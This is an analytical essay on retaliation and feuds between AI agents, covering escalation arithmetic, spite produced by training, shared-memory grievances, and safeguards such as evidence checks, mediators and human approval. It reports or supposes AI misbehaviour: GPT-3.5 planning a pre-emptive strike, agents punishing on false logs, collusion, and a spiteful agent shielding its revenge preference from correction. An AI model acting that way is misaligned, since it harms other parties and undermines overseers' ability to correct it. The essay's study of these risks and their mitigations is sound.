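*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of failures among groups of AI agents, which it divides into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It includes problems of commitment and trust among the causes. Retaliation can contribute to conflict when threats fail and to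 collusion when they succeed. It may have contributed to collusion in the German fuel market, which Hammond and colleagues list as an example.

Agents can end up in conflict even if both are honest and neither makes a mistake. Suppose A and B must agree how to divide 100 hours of computing time, or neither gets any. A thinks an equal split is fair. B supplied most of the equipment and thinks it should get 70. If each has committed to reject anything less than what it considers fair, they need 120 hours between them, so they can't agree and neither gets any.

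A could protect itself with a softer commitment. If A accepted B's demand for 70 hours with probability 5/7, B would expect 70 × 5/7 = 50 hours, the same as from an equal split. A slightly lower acceptance rate would make the demand worse for B than an equal split. If B made the demand anyway, most of these disputes would still end in a deal, though one that favors B. Generous tit for tat works the same way.

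Shifts in power can also lead to conflict. An agent that expects to grow much stronger can't easily convince a rival that it won't use its strength later, so the rival may prefer to attack while it still has a chance. GPT-3.5's plan to strike a neighbour that had just acquired nuclear weapons follows this logic.

### A feud that nobody started

Suppose agents A and B run different parts of a data centre. A network fault destroys work worth 10 units to each of them, and each agent's log contains a false record that the other caused the loss. Both retaliate at the same time. From then on, each responds in every exchange to the harm it received in the previous one.

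If each agent inflicts exactly as much harm as it received, each loses 10 units in every exchange. If each inflicts 1.2 times the harm it received, each loses 12 units in the first exchange, 14.4 in the second, and 10 × 1.2ⁿ in the *n*th.

| Harm inflicted, as a multiple of harm received | 1st exchange | 5th exchange | 10th exchange | Each agent's total loss over ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
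| 0.8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 24.9 | 61.9 | 312 |

*Losses in units, not counting the original fault.*

An extra 20% per blow more than triples the damage over ten exchanges, and by the twentieth exchange each blow would do about 383 units of damage. Proportionate retaliation keeps the feud at the same level until something else stops it. The feud fades only if each retaliation is smaller than the offence before it.

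Agents also have difficulty judging whether their retaliation is proportionate. If two agents each try to return exactly the harm they received but overestimate it by 20%, their retaliation will escalate, as in the bottom row of the table. To be sure that it fades, each would have to aim for less than 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the harm it thinks it has suffered.

Contrite tit for tat wouldn't help, because each agent believes that the other struck first.

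One agent can still end this feud alone. If A holds back for only one exchange, B doesn't attack in the next one, but A responds to B's latest attack, and the two go on taking turns. If A holds back twice in a row, it suffers one more attack and then both stop. This works only because these agents react only to the last exchange, whereas a Grudger would keep attacking.

### Training agents to value revenge

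The agents in that example would stop if somebody showed them the fault report. A spiteful agent might not, because it values the other agent's loss for its own sake. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce such an agent.

Training could make an agent spiteful in four ways. First, spite can act as a commitment to retaliate. If other agents give in to an opponent that visibly enjoys revenge, training will reward that trait. Second, if developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead of its rivals, an agent improves its chances by giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3, although this would hurt it if developers judged it on its own score. Third, a model may imitate people who retaliate even when it does them no good. Fourth, a model that has learned to punish for good reasons may keep doing so in situations where those reasons don't apply.

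People seem to have done something similar. Macé and colleagues cite a review suggesting that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and may choose forms of revenge that make no sense as a deterrent.

Spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent counts its opponent's losses as gains. Suppose a fight would destroy 10 units for each side. An agent that counts half of its opponent's loss as its own gain sees a net loss of only 5. If it counts all of that loss, it sees no net loss and has little reason to accept a settlement. This willingness to fight also makes its threats credible, so it is difficult to remove the danger while keeping the deterrent effect.

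A preference for revenge is more worrying than an aggressive strategy, mainly because preferences may last longer. An agent that wants revenge may try to protect that preference from later changes, as it would any other goal.

Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results rather than relative to their rivals' results, using fewer games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filtering vengeful behaviour out of the examples that models imitate. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and train the model not to respond spitefully.

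These are arguments about what training might do, and Macé and colleagues are not confident that their suggestions would work on an AI whose goals its developers had failed to control. There is also no good test yet that separates spite from useful punishment. One possible test is to let an agent punish a partner in the last round of a game, when nobody else will ever find out. An agent that cares only about deterrence should save its resources, although it might still punish out of habit, as in the experiments with people.

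### One grievance held by many agents

Human feuds spread through families and friends. Feuds between AI agents could spread faster, because thousands of copies of one model may share the same memory. Hammond and colleagues list network effects among the causes of multi-agent risk.

Suppose the false report about B goes into a memory that 1,000 copies of A can read. If the copies only stop dealing with B, B loses 1,000 partners because of one mistake. If each copy punishes B in proportion to the original loss of 10 units, B loses 10,000 units, which is 1,000 times the original loss. A rule about proportionate punishment therefore has to apply to the whole group, and the copies need some way to know that one of them has already acted.

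If the copies can't tell B from other agents that run on the same model, they may punish those agents too. Macé and colleagues count hostility towards a particular group as a type of spite, and say that training agents in rival groups could encourage it.

Shared memory can also help end a feud, since a correction can reach 1,000 copies as quickly as the accusation did. But the correction has to remove everything that followed from the false report. Otherwise the record will still contain accurate reports of B's attacks on the copies that punished it.

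### Limits on proportion, time and evidence

The data centre example suggests limiting retaliation by setting the penalty somewhat below the estimated harm, to allow for error, but this weakens deterrence. If a cheat gains as much as its victim loses and expects to repay only 80% of that amount, cheating is profitable even if the victim always catches it. Agents may therefore need to base the penalty on what the offender gained, as the measured retaliator in the Coin Game did, and use the lower figure only when they aren't sure who was responsible.

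A limit on how long agents may retaliate is useful if it applies to the whole dispute. If the agents in the example could retaliate for no more than three exchanges, each would lose 30 units under proportionate retaliation, or about 44 if they returned 1.2 times the harm they received. But if each act of retaliation counts as a new offence with its own three exchanges, the limit never takes effect. Ignoring small wrongs might prevent some disputes from starting, although the evidence for this in Younger's simulations was weak.

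Checking before retaliating matters most when partners are usually honest. Suppose a partner defects once in 1,000 moves, and a monitoring system detects every defection but also flags 1% of honest moves. Over 1,000 moves it will flag about 11, and an agent that retaliated against all of them would be wrong about ten times out of 11. If the agent retaliated only when a second, independent check with the same error rates also flagged the move, about one in 11 of its retaliations would be wrong.

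The second check must be independent, because asking another copy of the same model to read the same faulty log would add almost nothing. Checking also takes time, which a real cheat can use to do more damage. The agents could limit that damage by first taking steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a deal, and waiting for the evidence before doing anything permanent.

### Handing punishment to someone else

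A third party can collect evidence from both sides and impose a single penalty, which ends the cycle of retaliation. Language models have cooperated well in experiments with contracts and mediators, although the experimenters' software handled the enforcement. An outside enforcer needs power over both agents, and nobody would have that power over two governments' military systems.

Agents that already rely on retaliation may also be harder to police. Broadstreet's blog essay *Revenge* describes a model, developed by its author with Alain Schläpfer, in which members of a large group rarely meet the same partner twice but hear about one another through gossip. Cooperation can last in two kinds of culture. In a culture of honour, people punish cheats and cheat anyone known not to punish. In the other, people avoid known cheats and cooperate with everyone else.

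Outside enforcement suits the second culture well because a fine gives people one more reason not to cheat. In a culture of honour, the authorities punish avengers as well as cheats, which weakens the threat of revenge that had kept order. Cheating may even increase at first. Suppose cheating gains 2 points, the fine is 5 points, and the authorities catch only 30% of cheats. The expected fine is then 1.5 points, so cheating still gains 0.5 points on average. Fear of revenge might have prevented this cheating before the authorities banned revenge.

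The model also implies that groups that rely on retaliation will choose outside enforcement in fewer situations, so their culture can keep their institutions weak. In the historical record, blood revenge is common where there is no formal justice system. This fits the model but can't prove it, because weak institutions also encourage revenge, as Broadstreet acknowledges.

A marketplace for AI agents that wants to enforce its own rules may do better to start before its agents learn to depend on a reputation for toughness. If it starts later, it will have to catch most cheats from the first day, because agents that obey a ban on retaliation will look like easy targets. Avoiding known cheats takes less force than retaliating and is compatible with outside enforcement, but it doesn't protect an agent whose bad record is a mistake.

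### Human approval

The remaining safeguard is to let a person decide. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person just accepts what the system recommends. Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers who rely on an AI's advice may carry it out with minimal thought, in effect leaving the AI in charge. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The operator of the coding agent could have reviewed what it published, but told it to respond without asking.

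Nobody could review every reply when pricing programs answer each other within minutes, but a person could approve the few actions that are severe or hard to undo, if the system can safely wait for an answer. In the data centre, the agents could suspend their cooperation automatically but would need a person's permission to destroy anything.

The person also needs information that doesn't come from the agent requesting retaliation. Someone who sees only A's log will conclude that B attacked first and may approve the retaliation in good faith. People also don't naturally judge disputes calmly, as the laboratory vendettas showed. Requiring approval is more likely to stop a feud if the reviewer has no stake in the dispute and can see both agents' logs and the fault report.
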